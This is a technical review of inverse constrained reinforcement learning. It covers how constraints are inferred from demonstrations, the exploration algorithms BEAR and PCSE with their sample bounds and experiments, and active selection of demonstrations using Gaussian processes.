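# Reducing uncertainty about learned constraints through exploration, expert queries and updates during deployment

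## Why demonstrations leave constraints uncertain

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is the task of inferring the rules an expert obeys from recordings of the expert's behavior. It is a branch of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent learns to maximize reward. Reward alone often describes a task badly. For example, a driver wants to arrive soon, but there are things a driver won't do even to arrive sooner, and nobody has a complete list of them. So researchers record people or programs that already do the job acceptably, and try to infer the unwritten limits from these demonstrations.

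In this field, a constraint is a limit on what an agent may do, expressed either as forbidden states or actions or as a ceiling on accumulated cost. It need not be moral or legal. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a generic model of cars with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine may be unable to deliver more than 4 m/s². Recordings of that car on that road would reflect both limits.

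Demonstrations show only what the expert did, so constraints have to be inferred from what the expert never does, and most of that has nothing to do with any rule. Many sets of constraints usually fit the same demonstrations equally well. A system that has to act can avoid everything that might be forbidden and lose opportunities, or it can gather information that rules out some of the candidate sets.

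### Constrained decision problems

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It collects a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's problem with a bonus for randomness; without that bonus it reads

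$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \epsilon .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over runs of the policy, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Costs cannot be negative, so a budget of zero gives a hard constraint, under which the agent may never incur any cost. A positive budget gives a soft constraint, which limits only the average cost. If a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, then, ignoring discounting, a policy may collide in one run out of a hundred.

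Constrained reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$ given a reward $r$, a cost function $c$ and a threshold $\epsilon$. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the learner knows the reward and tries to infer $c$ by observing an expert. The feasible cost set contains every cost function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. This set tends to be large, so demonstrations leave the constraint uncertain.

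One could instead add the constraint to the reward as a penalty. This works for a single task, but Liu and colleagues show how it can fail on the next one. Suppose an expert passes up a route with a reward of 10 for a detour with a reward of 9. A penalty of 1.5 on the avoided route explains this choice. But if the detour's reward is only 8 in a new setting, the agent takes the route the expert avoided, because its reward is still 8.5 after the penalty. A learned prohibition would have kept the agent off that route.

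### Nine cells

An agent moves on a grid of three columns and three rows, where each cell is written as (column, row). It moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and tries to reach its goal in as few moves as possible. Some cells may be off limits. The expert starts at (1,1) and its goal is (3,1). The direct route through (2,1) takes two moves, but the expert takes four, going up to (1,2), across row 2 to (3,2), and down to the goal.

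If the expert obeys the constraints, the five cells on its path must be safe. If it is also optimal, every shorter route must break a constraint. There is only one shorter route, and (2,1) is the only cell on it that the expert did not enter, so (2,1) must be forbidden.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Row 2 | safe | safe | safe |
| Row 1 | safe (start) | forbidden | safe (goal) |

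Nine cells allow 512 possible sets of forbidden cells. Knowing that five are safe leaves 16, and the argument from optimality reduces these to eight. The demonstration can't narrow them further because any route through row 3 takes at least six moves, so the expert would take the same path whether those three cells were safe or forbidden.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm and counted the sets of forbidden cells that remained possible on a 5-by-5 grid with diagonal moves and a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration there were $2^{25}$, about 33.5 million. One demonstration left 262,144 if the learner used only the fact that demonstrated cells are safe, and 11,648 if it also used the fact that paths better by the task's objective are unsafe. After four demonstrations the counts were 256 and 3.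 The last three sets differ over two cells. At least one of the two must be forbidden, but no task on that grid has a better path that enters one without the other, so even demonstrations of new tasks could not determine which.

The same work has a more general limit. If an agent travels at most $\Delta x$ per step, demonstrations can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the forbidden region. Knowing this whole outer shell would still be enough to keep out an agent that starts outside, because the agent has to land in the shell before it can get any deeper. The bigger problem is that demonstrations often reveal only part of the shell.

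### Minimal and conservative readings

Given the eight sets, a learner could take the minimal reading and forbid only what is needed to explain the expert's behaviour, here (2,1). It could also take the conservative reading and forbid everything the expert never entered, which is (2,1) and all of row 3. The minimal reading can leave wrongly allowed states, which are unsafe states the learner treats as safe. Entering them causes violations, meaning breaches of the true constraint. The conservative reading can leave wrongly forbidden states, which are safe states the learner needlessly avoids.

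A learner can instead keep all the candidates and assign each a posterior probability, which is its probability given the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the candidate's prior probability times the likelihood of the demonstrations under it. With a flat prior and a perfect expert, each of the eight sets has a posterior probability of one eighth.

Real experts are not perfect, and Scobee and Sastry use a model in which better paths are merely more probable. For $N$ demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, none of which breaks the constraint set $C$,

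$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^{N}}\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}}e^{R(\xi)},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of path $\xi$ and $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R}$ over all the paths that $C$ permits. If a demonstration does break $C$, the likelihood is zero. Every extra prohibition that no demonstration contradicts either shrinks $Z(C)$ or leaves it alone, so it never lowers the likelihood. Left to itself, then, maximum likelihood ends in the conservative reading.

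The nine-cell example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each move reduces the reward by one unit and a run lasts at most six moves. With only (2,1) closed, the expert has one four-move route and nine six-move routes, counting those that double back, and it takes the observed four-move route with probability $1/(1+9e^{-2})$, or about 0.45. Closing row 3 as well removes six of the longer routes and raises the probability to about 0.71, so the extra constraint fits the demonstration better only because it leaves the expert fewer alternatives.

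To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that rules out the most probable undemonstrated behaviour, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. On a 9-by-9 grid, more demonstrations lowered the share of spurious constraints. But even with 100 demonstrations, the method never found the true constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and added three constraints that did not exist.

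Suppose the nine-cell agent has a new task, to go from (1,1) to (1,3). The shortest path takes two moves and passes through (1,2), which is safe. Under the conservative reading, the task is impossible because the goal is off limits. An agent using the minimal reading enters the goal, which violates the constraints in four of the eight candidate sets. For this task, the agent only needs to know whether (1,3) is allowed. Learning whether (3,3) is allowed would also cut the candidates from eight to four, but it would not help.

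### Estimation error and ambiguity

Estimation error is the uncertainty that unlimited data on the same task and the same expert would remove. After a single walk, a learner cannot be sure that the detour through row 2 was deliberate, because people make mistakes. It may not even know whether a step to the right from (1,1) would have led to (2,1). More walks and more trials of the moves would settle both points. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that the error in the inferred costs is no larger than a sum of terms that depend on the learner's errors in estimating the same two things, the expert's policy and the transition probabilities.

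Ambiguity, by contrast, remains even when the learner knows the expert's policy on the task perfectly. If the optimal expert walks from (1,1) to (3,1) a thousand times, it makes the same choice each time in every cell it visits, so the learner finds out nothing more about row 3.

The same distinction arises in the older problem of inferring rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses "experimental unidentifiability" for cases where two reward functions explain the agent's full policy in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. The definition excludes differences of scale, such as dollars against cents, which never change behaviour. The paper's remedy is to observe the agent in new environments, and a learner that can choose any transition probabilities needs only a few. In the nine-cell example, one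 demonstration of the walk to (1,3) would prove that cell safe.

How much additional demonstrations reduce the uncertainty depends on how one models the expert. A noisy expert would sometimes wander into row 3 if it were open, so its absence there is evidence that the row is closed. With the numbers above, ten identical walks would favour a closed row over an open one by about 95 to 1. The remaining uncertainty is estimation error, which shrinks with more data. A more careful expert would rarely enter row 3 even if it were open, so its absence there is weaker evidence. If the penalty for each move is five units instead of one, the same ten walks shift the odds by less than one per cent.

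More data may not reduce estimation error in practice. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trained several algorithms on two simulated robot tasks with two, four and eight times their original 40 human demonstrations. Most of the algorithms got worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits drifted between recording sessions, so that the larger datasets contained conflicting actions for the same situation. This hypothesis is plausible, and if it is correct, assuming unlimited data from the same expert also requires assuming that the expert behaves consistently over time.

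### How far watching alone now gets

Methods that infer constraints only from recordings have improved a good deal, and some recent ones make weaker assumptions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) does not assume a known reward or a single type of expert. It sorts demonstrations into groups, learns separate preferences for each, and infers the constraints that all the groups share. Other work pools tasks, including *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which trains the constraint as a classifier that separates the states a learned policy visits from those the expert visits.

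The clearest advance is *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), whose method needs no recordings of unsafe behaviour and no risky trials. It fits a model of the system's dynamics to the safe demonstrations, perturbs the expert's actions slightly, and simulates the results in the model. If a perturbed path would have received a higher reward than the expert's, the learner treats it as a probable violation, since an optimal expert would otherwise have taken it. This applies the earlier argument about (2,1) to robots with unknown dynamics.

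In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for the best earlier method tested. On five simulated robots, violations fell by 35 to 97 per cent relative to that method, though one four-legged robot still violated constraints on about 15 of every thousand steps. The method also assumes a known reward, and its imagined paths are only as reliable as the learned model is away from the demonstrations. More fundamentally, imagined paths with higher reward can reveal only constraints that keep the expert from getting more reward. On the nine cells, they would pick out (2,1) but provide no evidence about row 3.

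Papadopoulos and Vouros report a similar partial improvement. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, cut safety costs by 30 to 92 per cent on four tasks compared with an agent trained on reward alone, but the human demonstrators had incurred none. Older ICRL methods could be too lax or too restrictive. On a navigation task, two of them incurred higher costs than the agent trained on reward alone, and on a button-pressing task, one was so restrictive that it failed.

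### What further information costs

To get past this point a learner needs information that the recordings do not contain, and there are three places to find it.

The learner can explore the environment to find out what actions lead to and to improve its estimate of the expert's policy. Yue and colleagues measure how many samples this takes. Samples are easy to collect in a simulator, but Zhang and colleagues warn that exploring on a physical machine may itself violate the constraint that the learner is trying to find.

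A learner can ask an expert for a label, an action, a demonstration or a permission. On the nine cells, a single answer about (1,3) settles the new task without anyone stepping on a doubtful cell. Queries take human time, so the learner has to choose them well, and they don't always remove ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that in an earlier scheme, where a human actively helps an agent learn a reward, the reward stays unidentifiable as long as the two share only one environment.

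Finally, the learner can act on its current beliefs and revise them during deployment, as evidence arrives from sensors, corrections or mishaps. This may need no extra samples and little of anyone's time, but the learner risks violating a constraint. With a flat prior, an agent that finds out about (1,3) by walking there has an even chance of violating a constraint, and a hard constraint allows no violations.

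## Exploring where the cost estimate is least certain

An agent that explores at random spends most of its steps in places where its cost estimates are already good, and in a large environment it may never reach the places that matter. At ICML 2025, Yue and colleagues published two algorithms for choosing where to explore, BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction) and PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration). Both track how wrong the inferred cost of each action could still be and send the agent where that possible error is large.

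The agent knows the reward, but not the transition probabilities, the expert's policy or the cost. Each time it takes an action, it observes the next state. In every state it visits, it also observes an action that the expert would take there. It never observes a cost, even when it enters a forbidden cell, so it has to infer the constraint from the transitions and the expert's actions.

### An idea from reward inference

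The approach comes from the older problem of inferring an unknown reward. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) proposed an algorithm named AceIRL. The paper gives the example of an agent at a spot where four paths lead to different objects, one of them a treasure. An expert recommends a path that does not lead to the treasure. The expert may not want the treasure, or the path to it may be too hard. More recommendations at the same spot won't show which reason is right, so the agent has to find out what the paths are like.

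Earlier methods with guarantees on the number of samples assumed a generative model, a simulator that can start from any state and show the result of any action. AceIRL needs only ordinary episodes from a fixed starting state. It considers all the rewards under which the expert's policy would be optimal, bounds how far off the inferred reward could be for each state-action pair, and explores as if that bound were the reward.

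A greedy version of AceIRL needs at most about $H^5R_{\max}^2SA/\alpha^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the episode length, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\alpha$ is the target accuracy. Sampling every state-action pair equally often with a generative model has a bound of the same order, so the guarantee gets no worse when the agent has to reach states by acting in the environment.

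But Lindner and colleagues saw two faults in the greedy version. It explores where uncertainty has been high so far, which may not be where the next visits would reduce it most. It is also designed to reduce uncertainty about all policies, including those that could not be optimal. The full algorithm corrects both, and in simulations it did significantly better than more naive exploration. BEAR is similar to the greedy version of AceIRL, and PCSE adopts the full algorithm's restriction to policies that might be optimal.

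### The feasible cost set

A learner that knows the reward can check whether the expert passed up a chance to earn more of it. Let $A(s,a)$ be the reward advantage of action $a$ in state $s$, which is the expected total reward from taking $a$ once and then following the expert, minus the expected total reward from following the expert throughout. Let $Q^c(s,a)$ be the expected total cost of taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the expert, and $V^c(s)$ the expected total cost of following the expert from $s$ on.

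If the expert takes $a$, then $Q^c(s,a)=V^c(s)$. If the expert avoids $a$ although its advantage is positive, then $a$ must break the constraint, so $Q^c(s,a)>V^c(s)$. If the expert avoids an action whose advantage is not positive, no constraint is needed to explain the choice, and any cost is consistent with it. Yue and colleagues assume no more constraint than the expert's choices require, so in this last case they impose $Q^c(s,a)\le V^c(s)$, which under a hard constraint means the action has zero cost.

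A single expression covers all of these cases:

$$Q^c(s,a)=A(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a)+V^c(s),$$

where $\zeta(s,a)$ is a number that cannot be negative, and must be positive wherever the advantage is. The immediate cost of an action is its total cost minus the discounted cost expected from the next state onwards, $c(s,a)=Q^c(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^c(s')$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

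$$c(s,a)=A(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a)+V^c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^c(s').$$

In matrix form this is $c=A\zeta+(E-\gamma P)V$, where $E$ copies each state's value to all the actions available in that state.

The first term, $A\zeta$, represents the prohibition. The environment and the expert determine $A$, but $\zeta$ is free, because once a prohibition is severe enough to deter, behaviour does not reveal how severe it is. The terms in $V$ only shift cost between time steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a cost of 0.9 now and a cost of 1 at the next step add the same amount to the total. These terms change the total cost from a given starting state by the same amount for every policy, so they never change which policy costs more. Under a hard constraint the expert incurs no cost, so $V$ is zero along its path and only $A\zeta$ remains.

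On the nine-cell grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and $\gamma=0.9$, stepping into (2,1) brings the reward on the second move instead of the fourth. The step's advantage is $0.9-0.729=0.171$, so its cost is $0.171\zeta$, and if costs can't exceed 1, $\zeta$ can be anything up to about 5.8. A step up into row 3 has a negative advantage, so its cost is zero. The formula therefore matches the minimal reading and leaves out every cost function that forbids row 3, even though some of those are also consistent with the expert's behaviour.

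### From counts to a confidence width

The agent estimates each transition probability as the share of its trials of $a$ in $s$ that led to $s'$, and the expert's policy as the share of the expert's answers in $s$ that were $a$. Putting these estimates into the formula gives an estimated cost $\hat c$. To see how far off it can be, take any true cost $c$ and build $\hat c$ from the same $\zeta$ and $V$. Then

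$$|c-\hat c|\;\le\;\zeta\,\big|A-\hat A\big|+\gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)V^c\big| .$$

The second term is the direct effect of misjudging where an action leads. The first is less direct, because the advantage depends on the dynamics and the expert's policy together:

$$\big|A-\hat A\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big|(P-\hat P)\hat V^{r}\big|+\frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\big|(\pi^E-\hat\pi^E)P\,V^{r}\big| ,$$

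where $V^r$ is the expected total reward under the expert's policy and hats mark estimates. The factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ are there because a small mistake about one step repeats at every later step.

It remains to bound $\zeta$. Since a cost cannot exceed its maximum $C_{\max}$, Yue and colleagues take $\zeta$ to be at most $C_{\max}/A_{\min}$, where $A_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest advantage that is not zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, then limits the errors from $\hat P$ and $\hat\pi^E$, which shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ visits. Together these give a confidence width for each pair at iteration $k$:

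$$C_k(s,a)=\min\Big\{\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{\ell}{2N}},\;C_{\max}\Big\},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\frac{(3+\gamma)R_{\max}}{A_{\min}}+1-\gamma\Big],$$

with $\ell=\ln(36SAN^2/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the cost stays within this width for all pairs and all iterations at once. The $3+\gamma$ is a 2 from the dynamics and a $1+\gamma$ from the expert's policy. These constants, and the sample bounds below, are those of the 2024 preprint, which differs in places from the published paper.

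### BEAR

A wrong cost estimate does little harm in a place the agent can hardly reach. The error that matters is the one in a policy's total cost, which is at most the discounted sum of the widths along the policy's path. BEAR therefore replaces the reward with the width and solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The resulting policy passes through as much uncertainty as possible, given how hard each place is to reach.

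The agent follows this policy for a set number of episodes, records the transitions and the expert's answers, and recomputes the estimates and widths. Pairs it has visited often now have smaller widths, so the next exploration policy tends to visit other pairs. BEAR stops when the largest width, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, falls below the target accuracy $\alpha$. At that point, every cost function in the true set has a close match in the estimated set, and vice versa. Without the second condition, a learner could meet the guarantee by ruling out no cost functions.

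With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of samples is at most

$$n_{\text{BEAR}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\check\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\alpha^2}\right),$$

where $\check\sigma$ is the larger of $\sigma$ and $\sqrt2\,C_{\max}$, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Uniform sampling with a generative model has a bound of the same order. So what BEAR saves, as far as the theory goes, is the need for a simulator that can jump to any state. It does not promise fewer samples.

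Because $\sigma$ contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, the whole bound grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^6$. Moving from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ lengthens the agent's effective horizon about tenfold and multiplies the bound by roughly a million.

### PCSE

BEAR may send the agent to remote states that no sensible policy would visit. PCSE also maximises the discounted sum of widths, but it chooses only among policies that meet two conditions.

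A policy passes the cost test if its estimated total cost exceeds the lowest achievable estimate by no more than $4\alpha_k$ plus an allowance for the budget, where $\alpha_k$ is the accuracy reached so far. At the start, $\alpha_k is so large that every policy passes. As $\alpha_k$ shrinks, policies that are clearly too costly fail, but the truly optimal policy still passes with high probability.

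The other test requires a policy to earn at least as much reward as the best policy that currently looks safe, with a margin for errors in the estimates. Only a high-reward action can reveal a constraint, because the expert would avoid a low-reward action even without one. Yue and colleagues write in their conference poster that a policy that earns more than the expert must break the constraint, while one that earns the same or less may or may not.

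PCSE finds the best policy that passes both tests by optimising over the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. The objective and both tests are linear in these shares, so the search is a linear programme. The algorithm solves it by alternately adjusting the shares and the penalties for failing the tests. It then recovers the policy by dividing each action's share in a state by that state's total.

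Its bound is the smaller of two quantities:

$$n_{\text{PCSE}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\min\left\{\frac{\check\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\alpha_K^2},\;\frac{\sigma^2(6\alpha_{K-1}+\epsilon)^2SA}{\Delta^2\alpha_K^2}\right\}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the last iteration, $\epsilon$ is the constraint's budget, and $\Delta$ is the smallest cost advantage, meaning the least extra cost of a wrong action compared with the lowest-cost one. For the expression to be useful, $\Delta$ has to leave out actions with no extra cost, since it would otherwise be zero. The first quantity is BEAR's bound, so PCSE's guarantee is never worse than BEAR's. The second replaces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ with $(6\alpha_{K-1}+\epsilon)/\Delta$. It is smaller when the previous iteration was already accurate, the budget is tight and bad actions are clearly worse than good ones.

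Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the constraint is hard and the previous accuracy was 0.5. If the smallest gap is 1, meaning a wrong action costs at least 1 extra, the factor falls from 10 to 3 and the bound to about an eleventh of BEAR's. If the smallest gap is 0.2, the factor would be 15, which is more than 10, so PCSE keeps BEAR's bound. Frequent replanning also helps. An agent that collects many samples between updates has a coarse $\alpha_{K-1}$ when it finishes, and Yue and colleagues note that its exploration then tends towards sampling everything equally.

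### What the constants mean in practice

Both bounds contain $\sigma$, and it is large. With $\gamma=0.9$, a maximum reward and cost of 1, and a smallest advantage of 0.1,

$$\sigma=\frac{0.9}{0.01}\left[\frac{3.9}{0.1}+0.1\right]=3519 .$$

Almost all of this comes from dividing by the advantage, and an advantage of 0.1 is not unusually small. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, arriving on the sixth move instead of the seventh increases the discounted return by only $0.9^5-0.9^6$, or about 0.06.

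The width drops below its cap when $N>\sigma^2\ell/2$. On a grid of 49 cells with eight actions and $\delta=0.05$, this takes about 320 million visits to a single cell-action pair. Bringing the widths of all 392 pairs below the cap takes about 125 billion steps. Reducing the error in total cost to 1, a tenth of the largest possible total, takes about 38 billion visits per pair.

A capped width equals $C_{\max}$ no matter how often the agent has been there. While every width is capped, BEAR's exploration reward is the same everywhere, so every policy scores 10 and the reward can't be used to choose a direction. PCSE's cost test excludes nothing for the same reason. The width, used literally, therefore can't guide exploration in any run of practical length.

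Yue and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop computer, with episodes of at most 50 steps and a new exploration policy after each episode. That machine could not have run billions of episodes, so the learning curves presumably come from a version of the algorithm with a much smaller multiplier, which the theorem doesn't cover. The formula is also hard to use as written because $A_{\min}$ depends on the true dynamics and the true expert, which the agent has yet to learn.

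The true requirement may be far smaller than this, since the theorem gives only an upper bound and the paper leaves lower bounds to future work. The bound is more useful for identifying hard problems (long horizons, and experts who passed up only slight gains) than for deciding how long to run an experiment.

AceIRL's own width shrinks much faster. With the same grid, the same $\delta$ and a horizon of ten steps, it reaches 1 after about 28,000 visits at each time step, because AceIRL never divides by an advantage. A learner of costs has to work out whether an action the expert avoided would have earned more reward, and when the gain is tiny, a tiny error in the estimates can reverse the answer. Another option is to correct the reward instead of learning a separate cost. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025)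 compares how many samples each approach needs.

### Four grids and a maze

The experiments use four 7×7 grids, each with its own layout of forbidden cells. The agent starts in the lower left corner and can move in eight directions. Its goal is the upper right corner, or the upper left in the third grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and being in a forbidden cell gives a cost of 1. Each move has a 5% chance of sending the agent in a random direction instead. The expert is a policy trained with the true constraints.

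The preprint compares BEAR and PCSE with four other ways of exploring. Random exploration picks any available action. The $\epsilon$-greedy rule usually takes the action that currently looks best but sometimes takes a random one, less often as training goes on. Maximum-entropy exploration favours actions that keep past choices spread as evenly as possible. The count-based upper-confidence-bound rule takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which includes a larger bonus for actions with few trials.

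All six strategies reached similar reward and cost, close to the expert's, and PCSE needed the fewest samples. These results are learning curves averaged over five random seeds, and they support the claim that PCSE learns faster on small grids, where even random exploration eventually performs about as well. In the published version, Yue and colleagues compare PCSE with six other methods and report that it recovered the true constraints better than any of them.

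A weighted form of intersection over union measures how well the learner recovers the true constraints. Plain intersection over union is the size of the overlap between two regions divided by the size of the area they cover together, so a learner that finds two of four forbidden cells and marks no others scores one half. The weighted form also accounts for the size of the inferred costs, and it is negative when the inferred and true constraints don't overlap at all.

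In the second and fourth grids, the score levelled off below 1 because the learned constraints covered only some of the forbidden cells. Entering the others would have gained the agent nothing, so the formula gives them a cost of zero. This is the ambiguity described in row 3, and more exploration can't remove it. The learned constraints can therefore score low while the agent still performs at expert level, as long as the task stays the same. If the agent gets a new goal, the missing cells may lie on its best route, and it would treat them as allowed. The paper leaves the transfer of learned constraints to other settings for later work.

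Point Maze tests PCSE in a continuous space. A force in one of eight directions pushes a ball through a maze five metres square, where one square metre to the left of the centre is forbidden. The state is the ball's position and velocity, with random noise in the position. The ball almost never returns to exactly the same state, so counting visits doesn't work. Instead, PCSE fits a model of the density of past states, and multiplies the density at a state by the total number of observations to get a "pseudo-count". Yue and colleagues show the constraints PCSE inferred in Point Maze, along with its reward and cost during training. The sample bounds assume a finite number of states, so they don't apply here.

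### An expert in every state

The agent sees what the expert would do in every state it visits, which in practice means querying the expert at every step. This is a much stronger requirement than having a set of recorded demonstrations. A thousand episodes of 50 steps could require 50,000 answers, which would take a person nearly two eight-hour days at one answer a second. That is tedious but possible for one small grid, and infeasible for anything much larger.

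If the expert is a program, answers are easy to get, but someone already has a controller that performs the task and respects the constraint. The main reason to infer the constraint would then be to use it elsewhere, which the paper leaves open.

The expert must also be able to respond sensibly in states it would never enter. A careful driver can show how to stay off the pavement, but it is less clear what counts as expert driving once the car is on it. The derivation for hard constraints assumes that the expert can continue from any state without further cost, but deep inside a forbidden region every way out may incur some.

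Soft constraints add another difficulty because the theory then requires a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose the budget is 0.01 and this expert's expected cost is 0.007. If a more rewarding action is available, the expert could take it with some small probability and earn more while staying within the budget, so its original policy was not optimal. A deterministic expert can therefore be optimal only if it uses the whole budget or has no more rewarding action available, and real experts who keep a safety margin meet neither condition.

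### Violations while exploring

Neither algorithm keeps the agent out of forbidden states during learning. BEAR's exploration reward contains no cost, so it does not distinguish unfamiliar forbidden cells from unfamiliar safe ones.

PCSE's reward test makes violations more likely at first. It selects policies that earn at least as much as the best one that looks safe, and any policy that truly earns more than an optimal expert violates the constraint. The cost test should remove such policies as the estimates improve, but at first it admits every policy, so PCSE probably breaks the constraint most often early on. The cost curves don't show whether this happens, because they are meant to assess the safety of the learned policy and don't count the forbidden cells that the agent entered while exploring.

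These violations also give the agent limited information. It receives no penalty for entering a forbidden cell. It learns only where the crossing leads, from which it can infer that the expert passed up a shortcut. A map would often provide the same information, as would the simulated routes of Zhang and colleagues, which don't require the agent to enter forbidden cells.

Both algorithms fit best in a simulator, where constraint violations do no harm. However, if the simulator can start from any state, uniform sampling has the same guarantee as BEAR and is simpler, and only PCSE's second bound gives a reason to use a more sophisticated method. BEAR is most useful with a simulator that can only run forward from a fixed start, or with a real system in which violations do little harm. Where a single violation would be serious, the agent instead needs an algorithm that explores only from states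 already known to be safe.

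## Choosing the start and goal of the next demonstration

A robot can also learn where an obstacle is by watching an expert who already knows. Demonstrations take time, so it matters which ones the robot requests. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes an algorithm, GP-ACL (Gaussian process-based active constraint learning), that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration and lets the expert choose the route. If it chooses well, the expert's best route touches a part of the obstacle that no earlier demonstration has reached.

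On the nine-cell grid, a learner could test (2,3) by requesting a walk from (1,3) to (3,3). An optimal expert takes two moves if (2,3) is open and four, through row 2, if it is closed. But (1,3) or (3,3) may also be closed, and then the expert can't do the walk. GP-ACL has the same problem in continuous space.

### What a bend in the path reveals

GP-ACL represents the obstacle with an unknown function $g$ that is positive inside the obstacle, zero on its boundary and negative in free space. The rest of the expert's problem, including the dynamics and the objective, is known. In the experiments, the expert minimises the sum of its squared step lengths, which favours short, smooth paths.

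A string pulled tight around a post is straight wherever nothing touches it. Where it bends, the post must be pushing on it, at right angles to the post's surface. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express the same balance for any path $\xi$ that no small change can improve:

$$\nabla c(\xi)+\sum_t\lambda_t\nabla g(x_t)+(\text{known constraints})=0,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_t\,g(x_t)=0 .$$

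Here $c$ is the quantity the expert minimises and $\lambda_t$ is the strength of the push at step $t$. The last condition makes the push zero wherever the path does not touch the boundary.

Suppose an expert that can move freely passes through (0,0), (1,1) and (2,0). With squared steps as the objective, the balance at the middle position is

$$\lambda_t\nabla g(x_t)=2\,(x_{t-1}+x_{t+1}-2x_t)=(0,-4).$$

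Without an obstacle, the middle position would have been (1,0), halfway between its neighbours, so the obstacle must have pushed it up to (1,1). Since $g$ increases towards the inside of the obstacle, the obstacle is directly below (1,1). The learner can't separate the contributions of $\lambda_t$ and the steepness of $g$ to the 4, so it learns only which way the boundary faces.

Real vehicles also curve because they can't turn on the spot. For each step, the learner therefore solves a linear programme to check whether the known constraints alone could explain the path. If they can't, the path must be touching the unknown boundary, and a second linear programme finds a direction for the boundary that would explain the path. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) presented both programmes in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*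 and tested them on a simulated car that had to stay below a certain elevation on hilly ground. The first programme correctly found no contact on a path that curved only because of the car's dynamics.

The check misses some contacts along flat walls, because a path that runs along a flat wall is straight, just as it would be if the wall weren't there.

### Gaussian processes

The contacts are isolated points, but the learner needs an estimate of $g$ everywhere. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, in which the values at any set of places are jointly normal and nearby places usually have similar values. Given observations $Y$ at places $X$, it assigns every other place $z$ an estimate $\mu(z)$ and a variance $v(z)$:

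$$\mu(z)=k(z,X)\,[k(X,X)+\sigma^2I]^{-1}Y,$$
$$v(z)=k(z,z)-k(z,X)\,[k(X,X)+\sigma^2I]^{-1}k(X,z).$$

The function $k$ sets how strongly the values at two places are correlated, and $\sigma^2$ is the observation noise. If $k=e^{-d^2/2}$ for places a distance $d$ apart, one exact observation cuts the variance from 1 to 0.22 half a unit away, but only to 0.98 two units away. For a fixed $k$, the variance depends on where the observations are and not on their values, so the learner can predict where a new contact would be informative.

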